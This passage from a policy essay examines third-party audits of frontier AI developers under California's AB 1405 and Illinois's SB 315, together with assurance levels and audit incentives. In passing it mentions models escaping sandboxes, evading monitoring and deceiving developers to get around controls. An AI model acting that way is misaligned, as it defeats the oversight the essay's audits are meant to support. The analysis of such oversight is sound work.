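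These rules don't remove the verifier's most ordinary motive, the hope that the customer will hire it again next year. AB 1405 also became weaker before it passed. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on it, so they could begin negotiating the day after it ends.

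### Illinois audits each developer against its own rules

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts SB 315, which requires annual independent audits, with the earlier frontier laws in California and New York, which do not. The audit requirement applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The enacted version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

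Under the Senate's text, each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must explain how the developer sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from internal use. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

Suppose one developer's framework requires it to stop training when a model learns to evade monitoring, and another's requires only a meeting. Both developers could comply with this law by following their own frameworks. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have removed its pledge to pause development even under this law, but it couldn't have kept the pledge on its website and ignored it.

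Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have created a de facto national compliance standard, because developers operate in all three states. This is persuasive for disclosure, since the three laws require similar documents and no leading developer is likely to stop doing business in California. But developers who must all publish a safety policy can still publish different ones.

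The Illinois law's penalties are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is 0.6 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers. If following its framework would cost a developer $8 million, the fine alone would not persuade it to comply. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains, so an injured person can't sue under it.

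The audit report may matter more than the fine. If it shows that a developer ignored its own rules for containing models, a bank, cloud provider or insurer can read that before renewing a contract. Suppose such a report had a 50 per cent chance of driving away customers worth $20 million in profit. The developer's expected loss would be $10 million, far more than the fine. Customers would be penalising the developer using information that the law made available. This works only if the redactions leave enough detail in the report and customers can switch to another developer.

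Congress could go further with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, which would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers. It would combine the licences of SB 813 with the compulsory audits of SB 315.

### How much a verifier has to see

A legal duty to get an audit doesn't by itself make the audit thorough. The four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

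| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word | Near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier |
| AAL-3 | More than AAL-2, with fewer assumptions left unchecked | Not yet feasible |
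| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any significant way | Not yet feasible |

The escape from OpenAI's sandboxes shows why the level matters. An AAL-1 auditor could have asked OpenAI whether its sandboxes were separate and been told, honestly but wrongly, that they were. An auditor with AAL-2 access could have examined the systems and interviewed the engineers who ran them, and so would have had a better chance of finding the software repository the sandboxes shared.

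The evidence a verifier may need includes a model's inner workings, its training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. No developer could show all this to thousands of deployers. Some deployers compete with the developer, as Cursor does with OpenAI, and every extra copy makes a leak more likely. Most deployers also have nobody who could interpret the material. A single verifier can examine it under strict confidentiality and publish a conclusion that all deployers can use.

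Deployers would also need to know when that conclusion no longer holds. A developer might pass an audit in March and connect its test environments to a new network in April. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They also want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. An annual audit like the one in Illinois could come many months after such an event.

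To address the worry about lenient verifiers, they also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a verifier's accreditation, and standard contracts so that developers cannot shop around for easy terms. Several of the people behind these proposals work for organisations that perform AI audits or sell AI insurance, including METR, Apollo and AIUC, and would gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to scrutinise how many audits they recommend, but it is still hard for a deployer to inspect a developer.

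Illinois doesn't require any particular assurance level. The Senate's text lets auditors see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted documents. The developer can make them read the unredacted documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. This access could support something close to AAL-2, but much depends on how persistent the auditor is and whether a court would agree that a particular training log was necessary.

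California's AB 1405 requires auditors to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, so a bank could see from the report if nobody had examined the developer's internal test systems.

### Standards that spread without a mandate

A private standard does not always need the law behind it. No statute required Chrome to block unlogged website certificates, and the card brands made PCI DSS compulsory through contracts.

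The card brands had some indirect help from the law. American federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, so banks and shops bear most of the cost of fraud. This gave the banks behind the card networks a strong reason to demand better security. Browser makers had a reason to act without such a law, because false certificates endangered their users.

In both cases the gatekeeper had a reason to enforce the standard and a workable way to check it. An app store can check whether an app undresses people in photographs, but it loses little when the victim is a stranger, so liability could give it a stronger reason to enforce the standard. A cloud provider might have a good reason to care how a developer contains its unreleased models but no way to find out, so a compulsory audit would help more than liability.

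A private contract could also achieve some of this, as METR's access to Anthropic shows. But under a contract the developer can bargain over access, and Apollo accepted limits on what it may publish about OpenAI. An auditor with a legal right to the evidence doesn't have to give up the right to publish in order to see it.

Anthropic's position has moved towards legal compulsion. In 2024 it expected that the law would come to require some form of outside testing, but thought it too early to settle the details. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that fails its tests, as it can with aircraft. None of the three state laws lets anyone block or reverse a model's release merely because it fails an audit.

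Like the market, the new laws put little pressure on a developer that sells almost nothing. It has few customers to lose, and it escapes the Illinois audit, however capable its model, unless it or its affiliates bring in more than $500 million a year. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the definition mostly requires that someone has already been hurt. The main exception depends on the developer noticing that its model has deceived it to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.
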